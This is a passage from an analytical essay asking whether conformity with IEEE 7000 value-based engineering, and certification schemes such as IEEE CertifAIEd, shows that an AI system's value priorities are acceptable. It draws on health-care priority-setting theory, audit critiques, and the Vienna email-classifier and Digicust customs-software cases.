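Some countries first set up national commissions to state the principles that should govern priorities, but the principles proved too general and unclear to use. Proponents of VBE make a very similar complaint about lists of AI values. The philosopher Norman Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about principles. They disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, and about whether many small benefits can together outweigh one large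 one. Agreeing on a fair process is easier, and such a process allows people to agree on what is legitimate and fair even without a consensus on principles.

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update of the idea, set four conditions for such a process:

- **Publicity:** the grounds for the decision are public.
- **Relevance:** the decision rests on reasons that stakeholders can agree are relevant.
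- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge the decision, and the decision makers can revise it in light of new evidence and arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the other conditions are met.

More general requirements of justice still apply, so a decision that discriminates is unacceptable even if the process was fair. The health systems of Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden have applied the framework. It also influenced thinking at the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which advises on treatments for the National Health Service in England.

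*Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* quotes a researcher named Ham, who holds that priority setting has "no right answer" and that due process therefore becomes an important justification for a decision. Daniels needs only the weaker claim that reasonable people cannot agree on the answer. A patient who is refused the cancer drug may still think the decision wrong and yet have reason to abide by it. If an auditor found that a company had met all four conditions, the finding would support calling its ranking "acceptable" only in roughly the sense that people can reasonably be asked to live with it.

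The argument applies less clearly to a retailer than to a health service. Patients share a budget and, broadly, the aim of meeting the population's health needs fairly. The fashion shop's owner wants to sell clothes, and her customers have no obligation to help her do that. They can also shop elsewhere, so she may have less to justify to them. The analogy is closer for systems that people cannot easily avoid, such as software that a hospital or an employer imposes on them, where an organization most needs a justification.

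### IEEE 7000 against the four conditions

IEEE 7000 meets the publicity condition in part. Daniels holds that nobody can be asked to accept a decision about their own well-being without knowing the grounds for it. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* goes further and asks leaders to "push" the message out to all segments of the public. IEEE 7000 includes a process for transparency, which is more than most design methods offer. But the scope clause describes what the standard "allows" organizations to disclose, and in VBE the register is meant mainly for project managers and auditors. The public value statement that VBE recommends tells customers which values took priority, but it need not give the grounds for those priorities, which Daniels's condition requires.

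The standard does better on relevance and comes close to meeting that condition. Its three ethical questions bring out considerations that most people would recognise as relevant, and its ranking criteria exclude some reasons. In Spiekermann-Hoff's view, a company that ranked its values so as to profit from selling customers' data would be using people merely as a means. The telemedicine chief executive gave a relevant reason for putting equality first, which was that access to good specialists should not depend on what a patient can pay. But the organization also considers whether it can commit to the ranking in its business mission. That is a sensible question for a company, but a customer who is worse off under the ranking has no particular reason to care about the answer.

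VBE handles revision well, since it requires the organization to collect feedback on its value priorities after launch and returns newly discovered values to the ranking. But Daniels wants a mechanism through which the people affected can appeal, and IEEE 7000 largely leaves the organization to provide one. A customer who thinks the retailer ranked privacy too low can give feedback under VBE, but the organization interprets that feedback and doesn't owe the customer a reply.

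Enforcement is also almost entirely up to the organization, since the standard is voluntary. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains that voluntary regulation of the process can count as enforcement, so the condition can still be met. An independent certifier that checked conformity and could withdraw its certificate would provide such regulation. In the proponents' argument, the certifier would then both report that the process had been fair and give the organization a reason to keep it fair. The argument gets no such support when a company merely declares its own conformity.

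The weak points of such processes are familiar from medicine. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two earlier studies that tested intensive care units against the four conditions, and both found shortcomings in publicity and appeals. Institutions seem to find it easier to have good reasons than to publish them or let outsiders contest them. Daniels also draws a lesson from a study of two committees that decided on new medical technologies, where the single lay member on the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. An auditor of an IEEE 7000 project could apply this lesson by counting how many participants did not work for the company.

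An auditor could check all of this. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to evaluate the decisions of local health commissioners in England with an audit tool based on the framework. A certifier could add similar questions to an IEEE 7000 audit, such as whether the organization published its reasons and what happened to the last three complaints. Even a perfect score would be compatible with several rankings, because the conditions restrict which reasons count but don't set how much weight each one gets. Habit or commercial interest could still determine which ranking the organization chooses.

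### What an auditor can detect

If two retailers launch the same tracking app and only one has kept the records that IEEE 7000 calls for, an auditor who tests the apps will find no difference between them. With the records, she can look for at least three faults that she could not find by testing the app alone.

She can look for missing people by comparing the list of stakeholders with the list of those who took part. The telemedicine list included members of foreign minorities who did not speak the national language and had no insurance. If nobody at the workshops spoke for them, the two lists would show it within minutes. (A group that the team never thought of will be on neither list, and the auditor would have to notice its absence from her own knowledge of the setting.)

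An auditor can look for values that disappeared. Stakeholders in the telemedicine study worried that doctors who rated one another would become competitive, greedy and dishonest. If honesty came up in the workshops but had no entry in the final register, the auditor could ask who removed it and why. The team might have had a good reason, such as treating honesty as part of the trustworthiness of the ratings. If the register contained no reason for the change, that would suggest somebody had found the value inconvenient or lost track of it.

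Finally, she can look for requirements that nobody acted on. Suppose the retailer promises in the shop's register that an assistant will arrive within two minutes and lists understaffing as the threat, but leaves the column for controls empty, so there is no means of keeping the promise. A customer left waiting on a busy Saturday could not tell whether the retailer had broken a promise or never made one.

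The records also help to distinguish a judgement from an oversight. The retailer may have decided that slower service for customers without smartphones was acceptable, or it may have forgotten them. The app looks the same either way, but if the records show which happened, critics can challenge the judgement or the retailer can correct the mistake. Still, a gap in the register is stronger evidence against an organization than a full register is in its favour, because a team that has ranked its values badly can still fill in every row.

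### Who has endorsed the method

The earliest endorsement came from the ballot on the standard. Technology and Society reports that 154 experts took part at some stage, that the working group answered more than a thousand comments, and that 77 people voted, with 93% in favour. The participants were self-selected, so the vote shows broad support among people interested enough to join.

WU Vienna reports that BMW and UNICEF tested the standard successfully and that the City of Vienna made it part of its 2023 strategy agenda. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann in a debriefing interview that he would "definitely use it again". These reports come from the method's designer and her university. They are decent evidence that organizations find the process useful, but not that the rankings it gave them were acceptable.

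The strongest institutional endorsement is probably the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by specialists from the agency, defence ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus and Thales. It recommends that developers use VBE for all systems, and that a named and certified Value Lead oversee the whole design lifecycle. Its main reason is that published lists of AI values omit things that matter in defence, such as proportionality and self-protection, and do not help developers when values conflict. EU defence ministries approved the paper in December 2024, according to a contributor's university page. However, the paper calls its approach "food for thought", so its recommendations are not binding.

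The authors do not rely on VBE alone either. They write that systems "should" be designed with it, but that all design, use and testing "shall" comply with human rights law, the Geneva Convention and the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Those requirements, which include privacy and non-discrimination, are a list of the kind that the paper criticises. The authors also concede that few suitable indicators exist for measuring ethical practice.

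The European Defence Agency paper suggests that an assessor can verify full compliance with VBE by checking that the developer followed the process and supplied the necessary forms. For partial compliance, the developer can demonstrate either the process or its results. The results it names are a system description, lists of values, prioritized value clusters, EVRs and a risk assessment. An assessor could confirm that a developer had produced all of these without judging whether the priorities were acceptable.

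## The view that conformity shows only that a procedure was followed

The opposing view starts from clause 1.3 of IEEE 7000, in which ISO/IEC/IEEE neither guarantee an ethical system nor prescribe what is ethical. Under that clause, the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use the standard, and on whether the organization then follows their recommendations. A certifier can read what those people chose and visit the organization to see whether it followed through, but she has no agreed way to grade anybody's moral capabilities.

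The clause sets other limits too. The standard does not tell individual engineers what is right or wrong in their own work, has no advice for whistleblowers, and does not imply that an organization that follows it is ethical in other respects. What the clause does claim is that such an organization is "cognizant of its social responsibility", and a company can be well aware of a responsibility and still discharge it badly. IEEE adds in the notices at the front that it does not verify "the soundness of any judgments contained in its standards", and that complying with a standard is not the same as complying with the law. (Those notices appear in every IEEE standard, so they are less telling than clause 1.3, which concerns this one.)

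### Two conforming organizations, opposite priorities

In the telemedicine case, the researchers and the chief executive started from the same 14 value clusters, but the researchers wanted to put doctors' knowledge first and the chief executive wanted to put equality first. If two firms made those two choices and documented them equally well, both would conform to IEEE 7000 and could get the same certificate. A buyer could not tell from the certificate which value either firm had put first.

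Both rankings may be acceptable, so the certificate may still have some value as evidence. That depends on how often organizations with unacceptable rankings also earn it. In an invented example, 70 of 100 products have acceptable priorities, 63 of those would earn a certificate, and so would 18 of the other 30. A buyer who knows only that a product is certified should then put the chance that its priorities are acceptable at 63 in 81, or about 78%, up from 70%. If 27 of the 30 would earn a certificate, the chance would stay at 70%. To show that the certificate is worthless as evidence, critics therefore have to establish that organizations with bad priorities would pass about as easily as the others.

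Most of the critics were writing about value sensitive design, lists of AI principles, earlier IEEE ethics guidelines, or auditing in general, so their arguments count against IEEE 7000 only where it has the same faults. The disclaimers and the doubts of the UK committee that wrote the foreword to the British edition apply to the standard directly.

### Held values and good values

In 2010 Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design has no method for "distinguishing genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) takes up this objection. Research showing that people hold a value does not establish that they should, and philosophers call that inference the naturalistic fallacy. Even if 80% of the fashion shop's customers are happy for the retailer to track them, the retailer needs an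 argument for ranking quick service above privacy, particularly one that it could give to the other 20%.

The same gap appears when values conflict. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists the three most prominent problems with value sensitive design, one of which is that it cannot justify the trade-offs designers make.

Batya Friedman and David Hendry, who developed value sensitive design, deliberately left out an ethical theory. They thought moral discourse was "rife with disagreement" anyway, according to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026). The omission is reasonable in a design method, which people who disagree about ethics have to be able to use, but it is harder to justify in a certificate, because a buyer who doesn't share the designers' moral views can't learn from it whether she ought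 to accept the result.

VBE's defenders have a better answer, since their method does use three ethical theories, but it uses them to ask questions. A utilitarian would list the consequences of tracking customers, add up the good and the bad, and pick the option with the best total. A team following IEEE 7000 makes the list and then passes it to top management, who evaluate how important each value is to the system. The theories are useful for helping people notice values, but the method leaves out the part of each theory that they would use to decide what to do.

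VBE also draws on Scheler, who did rank values. A 2021 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, which discusses the draft standard (P7000), sets out his levels. Pleasure is at the bottom, followed by usefulness, then whatever ennobles a person's character, then the good, the beautiful and the true. The top level is what Scheler calls the sacred, which on this account needs no religion and includes justice, peace and love for others. An auditor who applied this scale to the telemedicine case might well side with the chief executive, because equal access to doctors is a matter of justice, while medical knowledge belongs with the true, one level down.

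That would be a real test of a ranking. However, in the standard's overview, top management judges the importance of each value, which isn't the same as placing it on Scheler's scale. An organization could also reasonably ask why it should believe Scheler. The scale creates a problem for the workshops too. According to the magazine article, people feel the lower values most readily and find the higher ones hard to perceive. If so, participants will talk mostly about convenience and usefulness, and a team that honestly counts what they mention may rank the values in reverse.

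Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to adopt a theory openly. They favour "mid-level" theories, which have a handful of principles for one field. The best-known example is principlism in medical ethics, whose four principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both accept that researchers should respect patients' autonomy, even though they disagree about why. Jacobs and Huldtgren reject grand principles such as "maximise utility" as too abstract to settle particular cases. They also reject reasoning purely from one case to the next, because deciding which similarities matter takes a principle.

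This would help an auditor, who could compare a ranking with the principles the organization had adopted, but rankings could still differ. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people vary greatly in how they balance such principles in a particular case, and they would leave the choice of theory to the designers. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes a version for healthcare robots that Aimee van Wynsberghe built on care ethics, with four elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Attentiveness could support either a nursing home robot that checks on residents at night or one that leaves them in peace.

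Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI, and only two derived their values from an explicit ethical theory. Their search makes such studies look somewhat rarer than they are, because they excluded studies that modified the method, and adding a theory is one way to modify it.

### Agreement that stops at the principle

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) appeared two years before IEEE published the standard, and it mainly criticizes the lists of AI principles that VBE's proponents also dislike. Mittelstadt found the agreement among the lists encouraging but thought it too early to celebrate, because it hid deeper disagreement. People can sincerely hold conflicting ideas of what words like "fairness" and "dignity" mean, so they can all sign the same list without agreeing on what to do. Two teachers might both want a fair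 AI tutor, for example, and discover only at the design stage that one wants equal time for every pupil and the other wants more time for the weakest.

VBE's answer is to work out what each value means in context, step by step. Mittelstadt objects to this too, arguing that the justification for a principle does not carry over to the requirements derived from it, so each step needs its own. Nearly everyone agrees that privacy matters, but that doesn't show that a consent notice is the right way to protect it in a shop, or that the notice is good enough if nine out of ten older customers understand it. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* cites a similar remark by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who says that getting from values to a design is "hardly deductive" because "more than one specification is possible". The retailer can record its reason for each step in the Value Register, but a certifier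 who confirms that every row has a reason has not yet judged whether those reasons are good.

Mittelstadt calls such design methods "largely procedural, not functional". They bring values and stakeholders into the process, but they do not let a team inject a value into the product, and they are poor at showing how far the finished product reflects it. VBE does better here than the methods he had in mind, because its EVRs can include testable thresholds, but testing against them does not check the value ranking.

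Mittelstadt also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with health care that the proponents rely on. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and the law and their profession hold them to it. A private AI developer's main duty is to its shareholders. Without a common aim, he argues, ethical decision-making becomes competitive rather than cooperative, and a company has much less reason than a hospital to concede an argument.

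The best reply comes from the same paper. Mittelstadt writes that "Ethics is a process, not a destination", and he regards lasting disagreement as a mark of serious ethical thought. He recommends inclusive design, transparent ethical review, documentation and independent ethical auditing, and IEEE 7000 supplies or supports much of that. So his argument leaves room for such a process, but it counts against treating a completed process as proof that somebody has settled the hard question, which a certificate encourages people to do.

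### Who chooses the stakeholders

According to its abstract, IEEE 7000 supports communication with "selected stakeholders". The organization selects them, its Value Lead groups what they say, and its executives then rank the groups. The organization therefore takes part in every stage leading to the ranking, and it has the most to gain from a convenient one.

Suppose the fashion retailer doesn't cheat. It invites regular customers from its loyalty scheme, because it has their addresses and they are likely to come. These people already let the shop record what they buy, and after a free and friendly discussion they put helpfulness above privacy. Customers who pay in cash because they dislike being recorded were never on the mailing list. Every step after the invitation may be faultless, and the retailer may honestly believe that it listened to its customers.

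Critics have made this complaint about value sensitive design for years. Manders-Huits pointed out that it gives no clear guidance on identifying stakeholders, and Cociancig and Heuer found that the AI studies rarely explain how they identified them. Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating any phase, so most had no later round in which to find stakeholders they had missed. IEEE 7000 improves on this by making the stakeholder list part of the documented process, so an auditor can at least ask about anyone missing from it.

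In openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience*, Marc Böhlen, who contributed to an earlier set of IEEE ethics guidelines for AI, worried that the project had "no diversity of goals", which a longer list of participants would not fix. He granted that its some 1,100 contributors would bring many perspectives, but he thought its organizers wanted to get AI to market and that the emphasis on inclusive discussion was almost a smoke screen for that. A retailer could do the same thing on a small scale by asking customers how they would like it to track them, but not whether it should. VBE guards against this by requiring the team to consider whether to build the product at all, but the people who consider that question are usually the ones who thought of the product.

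The process in IEEE 7000 also includes no one whose job is to resist, as its Value Lead only guides the work. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review article, describes a different role proposed by Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer, a "values advocate" in each design team who would deliberately build values into the design as well as discover them.

In the organization's defence, somebody has to choose the participants, because there is no list of the people a product affects, and the organization knows more than anyone else about where the product will go. Letting outsiders nominate some of the participants would be a sensible compromise. If a consumer group had picked half the people at the retailer's workshop, a certificate that recorded this would be worth noticeably more.

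### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, developed a more general suspicion of audits in the 1990s. His book *The Audit Society* describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, the environment and teaching, which he traces to political demands for accountability and control. Organizations' internal control systems took on a public role, and people reshaped their work so that an auditor could check it. But the public came to expect more of audits than they could deliver. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to the idea that an audit can reassure people simply because it took place.

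A team that expects an audit may write its Value Register for the auditor. It would list a control for every threat and summarize an angry meeting with stakeholders as "stakeholders raised concerns, which the team addressed". Other companies would then buy the register as a template. After reading twenty such registers, an auditor may have become very good at spotting empty cells without getting any better at recognizing a bad ranking of values.

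Böhlen cites an example from the earlier IEEE guidelines, which proposed a care robot with a button marked "why did you do that?" The button would satisfy a transparency requirement even if the robot always answered that it did what its programmers told it to. He says a company can tick the transparency box "in a cheap way or a deep way", and he saw nothing in the scheme to distinguish the two. At worst, he thought, the scheme could help unscrupulous firms bring questionable products to market under a seal of approval.

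The spread of such certificates would not show that they work. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* notes that audit requirements keep expanding despite widespread criticism, and that, according to existing theories, organizations adopt practices of doubtful efficacy because these confer legitimacy. A company may want an ethics certificate for the same reason.

Power's thesis has critics. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges its extraordinary success but, as her title indicates, rejects the label. Whether audits change what organizations do has to be measured, and a general account of modern society cannot replace that measurement. A more specific reply is that an auditor can repeat some of VBE's tests, such as the one on the retailer's consent notice, and repeating a test is plainly more than a ritual.

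Repeatable tests exist only for the lower levels of the register. Böhlen allows that an ethics compliance industry might, after some excesses, become useful, as global safety standards did for cars. But car makers and regulators had crashes to count, and a company that wrongly puts helpfulness above privacy may cause no comparable event.

### Is there a substantive floor?

Defenders of IEEE 7000 can answer all of these critics by arguing that it is more than a procedure. It includes a question about duties, a check against the law and international guidelines, and leaders who take responsibility. Together these might require a conforming organization to reject certain value rankings, no matter what its stakeholders and managers want.

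The duty question looks the most promising because duties are supposed to hold whatever people want, but the process treats a duty as one more value for management to rank. If nobody may deceive a patient, then honesty should be taken off the list and made a condition on everything else. Ranking it, even first, would imply that enough of something else could outweigh it. The question also depends on somebody in the room having the relevant principle and mentioning it.

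The legal check comes after management has ranked the values. The law already binds the organization, so the check helps to find a breach early but hardly adds a new limit. The guidelines could add one, but many of them consist of the vague terms that Mittelstadt criticized, and a competent manager can reconcile almost any ranking with a principle such as respect for human dignity.

Taking responsibility may well make executives more careful, but it excludes only the rankings that they would be ashamed or afraid to defend.

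Here are four priorities that a maker of care robots for nursing homes in the EU might consider:

| Priority | Duty question | Legal check | Leaders' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above privacy: the robot secretly films residents in the bathroom so that it can reach a fall sooner. | Somebody will probably object. | Breaks data-protection law. | Few executives would sign. |
| Customer satisfaction above equality: the robot answers residents of one ethnic group first, because their families complain most. | Somebody will probably object. | Breaks discrimination law. | Few executives would sign. |
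| Companionship above honesty: the robot tells residents with dementia that it missed them. | Depends on whether anyone present thinks this is wrong. | Probably passes. | An executive may sincerely think it kind. |
| Efficiency above human contact: the robot takes over the evening round, which was some residents' only conversation of the day. | May not come up, since few people think of conversation as a duty. | Passes if the home meets its staffing rules. | Easy to sign, because it saves money. |

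The process should stop the first two, so it does set a minimum. But the law would forbid them even without IEEE 7000, and the minimum would be lower in a country with weaker laws. The process might or might not stop the robot that pretends to have missed people, depending on who came to the workshop. It would probably allow the last one.

Reasonable people could defend the maker's ranking of values, since the home might spend the savings on more daytime staff and some residents might prefer the robot. Others would find the ranking appalling. A family choosing a home would want to know who is right, but the certificate would show only that the maker had followed the steps and, if the legal check was competent, had probably not chosen anything grossly illegal.

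Other design methods are more ambitious. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance (whether people go along with a product) from moral acceptability, and calls for critical scrutiny of stakeholders' values when assessing moral acceptability. IEEE could add a similar requirement to its standard and let certifiers enforce it. Certifiers would then need criteria for judging the values, and two certifiers assessing the same robot would have to reach roughly the same verdict.

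## The view that products should be assessed against set criteria

To judge a product's value priorities, and not only how its maker arrived at them, a certifier needs criteria that the maker did not write. People who take the third view want an outside body to set those criteria in advance and an independent assessor to check the system against them. The fashion retailer's app would fail if it tracked customers without telling them, however carefully the retailer had consulted people beforehand.

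With set criteria, the retailer would no longer decide what its product must do to pass. A buyer could compare two products, since both had to meet the same requirements, and an assessor could examine a system whose maker had not used IEEE 7000. The drawback is that somebody must decide in advance which values to test for, and VBE is based on the idea that those values depend on the context.

IEEE itself runs a programme of this kind, called CertifAIEd, alongside its process standard.

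### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

IEEE launched the programme in October 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), almost three years before it published IEEE 7000. It planned a certificate and a mark for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. A little over a year after the launch, I-Connect007 reported that the first phase was complete and that an expert group had written criteria for all three.

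IEEE added criteria for privacy in a later phase. Hessami (2024), who chaired the IEEE 7000 working group, also lists a set on responsible governance, but the IEEE Standards Association now describes the programme in terms of the first four sets.

### What the criteria require

CertifAIEd groups its criteria into suites, one for each value. The experts who wrote a suite first listed "drivers", which help an organization achieve the value, and "inhibitors", which hinder it. In IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022), for example, human oversight is a driver and poor record-keeping is an inhibitor. The table gives the number of each and an example of what an assessor would look for.

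| Suite | Drivers | Inhibitors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 6 | 3 | Users know when they are dealing with an AI system and can opt out of it. |
| Accountability | 5 | 3 | The organization has an emergency procedure, such as a "red button", for serious errors. |
| Algorithmic bias | 6 | 1 | The organization does not move a system to a new setting without testing it there. |
| Privacy | 7 | 5 | The organization controls what happens to data and models when it retires the system. |

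Each driver or inhibitor leads to one or more ethical foundational requirements (EFRs). An organization writes the similarly named EVRs of IEEE 7000 for its own system, whereas IEEE's expert groups wrote the EFRs for everyone. IEEE marks each EFR as mandatory or recommended and specifies who has to meet it (the developer or the operator, for instance), what evidence they should supply and how the assessor should score that evidence.

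IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022), for example, requires that users know whether they are dealing with an AI system. The evidence includes a way of informing people before they use the product, such as a pop-up box, and a way to opt out, such as speaking to a human operator. The assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3 "meets baseline requirements" and is usually enough to pass, though a requirement that guards against a particularly serious risk may need a higher score.

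The number of requirements a product has to meet rises with its risk. A low-impact product has to meet only the smallest subset of a suite, while one likely to harm people's health, safety or well-being has to meet all of it.

Much of the evidence consists of documents about the organization. The accountability suite has an inhibitor called "rubber stamping", which covers companies that follow the letter of an ethical requirement but ignore its spirit. To show that it isn't doing this, a company can supply organizational charts, annual reports, minutes of board meetings on ethics, and questionnaires from business partners and interested third parties. The questionnaires might reveal something, but a company that only wanted to look responsible could easily produce the rest. This is close to what Power feared, although the criteria were plainly written with that danger in mind.

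The bias suite comes closer to testing the system itself. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) requires an organization to supply test results on local data and records of the system's performance before and after correction. However, the organization still sets some of the pass marks, because it defines the "accepted performance threshold" and chooses and justifies the level of bias at which it will intervene. The assessor can reject a poor justification, which an auditor of IEEE 7000 could not do under that standard alone, but she has no figure of her own to replace the organization's.

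The published specifications contain only the top level of each suite, and assessors also use one or two more detailed levels. IEEE's experts write that certification cannot cover every eventuality and becomes less effective over time without updates. They also state that the accountability specification is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", because it did not go through IEEE's consensus process.

### From enquiry to mark

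A brochure from IEEE sets out four steps for a company that wants the mark:

1. **Enquiry.** The company and an authorized assessor identify the product, describe its concept of operations, and agree on the scope, budget and timetable.
2. **Ethical profiling.** They agree on which values the product affects and how strongly. The resulting profile determines the product's level of risk and which suites apply.
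3. **Assessment.** The assessor supplies the criteria. The company collects evidence for each one, gets the assessor's feedback, and submits a Case for Ethics.
4. **Certification.** A separate certifier reviews the Case for Ethics independently, writes a report, and issues the certificate. The company can then use the mark, and IEEE lists the product in a registry.

The central document is the Case for Ethics, which a company must have to get the CertifAIEd mark. It resembles the "safety case" in which the builder of a railway signalling system argues that the system is safe. Annex I of IEEE 7000 also covers the Case for Ethics, but only as guidance.

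The second step gives the maker more influence than the third view would seem to allow. The retailer did not write the privacy criteria, but it helps decide whether they apply. If it could persuade the assessor that its tracker hardly affected privacy, it might never have to meet them. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, IEEE can adapt the criteria "to fit organizations' needs". This is reasonable, since a thermostat and a hospital robot need different treatment. The certifier in the fourth step might also notice a missing suite. But the same assessor who helps draw up the profile also coaches the company on its evidence, so much depends on how critically the certifier reads the file.

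The maker's values also enter through an accountability requirement that the organization relate the ethical profile of its system to its own "ethical policies and values". This checks that the organization is consistent, but it would not detect problems in the policies themselves.

In 2026, buyers may also see a logo with the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", which means much less than the mark. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*, a person who has passed two courses can do a "basic review" of a system and submit it to a separate registry. The licence costs the assessor $999 a year, and the listing costs the company $499 a year. The company can later upgrade to full certification for a single payment of $2,999, less the listing fee.

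The association states that these assessments "do not meet the requirements" for a certified product, and the published steps include no review by a separate certifier. Yet it advertises that the logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI". A buyer who doesn't know the scheme could easily assume that an assessed product has passed.

### Whether the mark attests conformity with IEEE 7000

The criteria in at least three of the suites were probably not derived from IEEE 7000, because IEEE's experts had finished them before that standard came out. The testing company TÜV SÜD nevertheless writes, in a press release about the certificate it issued to a customs-software company, that the criteria "were derived from the IEEE 7000-2021". The experts could have drawn on the draft, and Hessami worked on both the standard and the criteria. But IEEE describes the criteria as "independently developed"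 and does not list IEEE 7000 among the sources it consulted for transparency, accountability or bias.

Accounts from the launch also present the two as separate projects. IAPP's *Should we create a certification for AI ethics* describes ECPAIS as an "industry connections program" that IEEE launched in addition to its standards projects. According to Associations Now's *IEEE Program Tackles Challenges of Ethics in Automation* (2018), the programme "complements" those standards.

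What the criteria require of a company matters more than where they came from. A company could meet all the published requirements and earn the mark without asking its stakeholders the three ethical questions, ranking its core values or keeping a Value Register. It could also fail the transparency suite despite following IEEE 7000 exactly.

The two schemes share some vocabulary. According to IEEE, the advanced course for assessors covers the concept of operations, the elicitation of ethical values and the Case for Ethics, all of which also appear in IEEE 7000. But the CertifAIEd process uses the discussion of values mainly to determine the level of risk and choose the suites, while IEEE 7000 uses it to produce the ranking that is supposed to guide the design.

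### An email classifier in Vienna

The first product to go through CertifAIEd belonged to Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that runs public transport, energy supply and cemeteries. Dietmar Schabus, the data scientist who developed the product, describes the process on the IEEE Standards Association's blog.

The group's energy company received more than 1,000 emails from customers a day. One employee spent the entire working day skimming them and assigning each to one of about 15 categories, so that it reached the right team. The work was tiring and monotonous. In 2019, Wiener Stadtwerke began training a machine-learning system on several hundred thousand old emails that staff had sorted by hand. The system only chooses the category, and a person still reads every email, decides what to do and writes the reply.

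Schabus and his colleagues explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. The panel rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. They concluded that the overall risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant suite, so they applied only part of that suite and none of the others.

Some of the remaining 43 criteria were technical, such as error analysis and the handling of false positives, while others concerned the organization, such as human authority and the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". Wiener Stadtwerke gathered evidence for each, from software details and screenshots to minutes of meetings, and submitted a 150-page Case for Ethics. The panel commented on how far the company had met each criterion and what it could improve, and confirmed that the case justified certification.

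*KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, a set of slides by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), describes how the pilot's work was divided. The company led in describing the system and supplying the evidence, while IEEE led the risk assessment, the choice of suite and the evaluation. The choice of criteria may therefore have been more independent in the pilot than in the present process, in which the company and the assessor agree on the profile.

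In other ways it was less independent. IEEE designed the scheme, chose the criteria, judged the evidence and awarded the mark, all in a joint pilot whose success would help launch its programme. IEEE may also have tried out its criteria on the same product. The sources for the bias suite include a September 2019 trial report on sorting customer emails, though IEEE does not name the company.

The public has little information for judging the result. In a comment under Schabus's article, a reader who was considering the framework asked to see the whole report and to know what the 26 values and 43 criteria were. Without such details, an outsider knows that five experts read 150 pages and were satisfied, but not how often the classifier sends an email to the wrong team.

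The case was also easy, because almost nobody would object to a computer sorting emails that a person will then read. Speed and care might still have conflicted, since a system that sorts most emails quickly could misdirect an unusual one from a customer whose heating has failed. The criteria on errors and delay touch on this conflict, but they would lead an assessor to ask whether the company had dealt with such errors, not whether it had been right to value speed so highly.

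The IEEE Standards Association's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) presents the city as the first in the world to earn the mark. This makes the achievement sound bigger than it was, because the mark was for one low-risk email classifier at a company the city owns.

### Customs software and a year of assessment

Digicust, an Austrian start-up, sells AI software that automates customs clearance. TÜV SÜD spent about a year on the assessment, finished it in summer 2024, and issued its first CertifAIEd certificate. The assessment covered technical features and ethical aspects, and took all four suites into account.

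This example demonstrates the third view better than the Vienna pilot does, because TÜV SÜD had not written the criteria and has carried out inspections since 1866. The process took a year, which is long for a start-up's software, so it was probably more than a formality.

The published evidence is thinner, though. It is a press release from the certifier, with quotations from the man who led the audit and from Ahmad Haj Mosa, a co-founder of Digicust. The release contains no scores, risk level or examples of changes Digicust had to make. Haj Mosa says the certificate "ensures" that the company's products are trustworthy and meet applicable safety standards. That claim goes well beyond what the four suites cover.

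The most serious conflict of values in customs software is also likely to involve safety. TÜV SÜD explains that ethics matters in this field because customs checks keep unsafe goods out. Importers want fast clearance, but careful checks protect the children who will play with imported toys. The accountability suite would require Digicust to manage its errors and keep a person in charge, but it would not settle how many hours of delay are justified to stop one dangerous toy.

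### Certificates for people, and Vienna's goal

The Austrian Standards certificate in VBE is closer to IEEE 7000 than the CertifAIEd mark is, but it attests to a person's competence. Austrian Standards' *Zertifizierungsprogramm P90 Certified Value-based Engineering Ambassador (VBE-A)* (2024) limits certification to natural persons, so a company or product cannot hold the certificate.

Candidates need either relevant training or a year of relevant work experience. The exam lasts 60 minutes and has 30 multiple-choice questions, half of them about a case study. Candidates may consult books, notes and the internet. The pass mark is 60%, or 108 of 180 points. The certificate lasts three years, and holders can renew it without another exam if they show further training and relevant work.

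An open-book test is a sensible way to check whether someone can work with a standard, because engineers can also consult the text at work. But the test covers a modest level of competence. Someone who passes should understand how the standard ranks values and be able to help compile a Value Register. Multiple-choice questions are a poor way to test whether someone would notice that nobody at the workshop spoke for uninsured patients, or would tell the chief executive.

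In October 2024, Vienna set a goal of at least one certification against IEEE 7000 as part of its work on mein.wien, an online portal for residents. *Digitale Agenda Wien 2030*, a March 2025 progress report by the city, describes a three-day workshop on the portal. More than 15 city experts, from fields such as data protection, health and social affairs, identified about 200 "value constellations", which the city intends to translate into system requirements.

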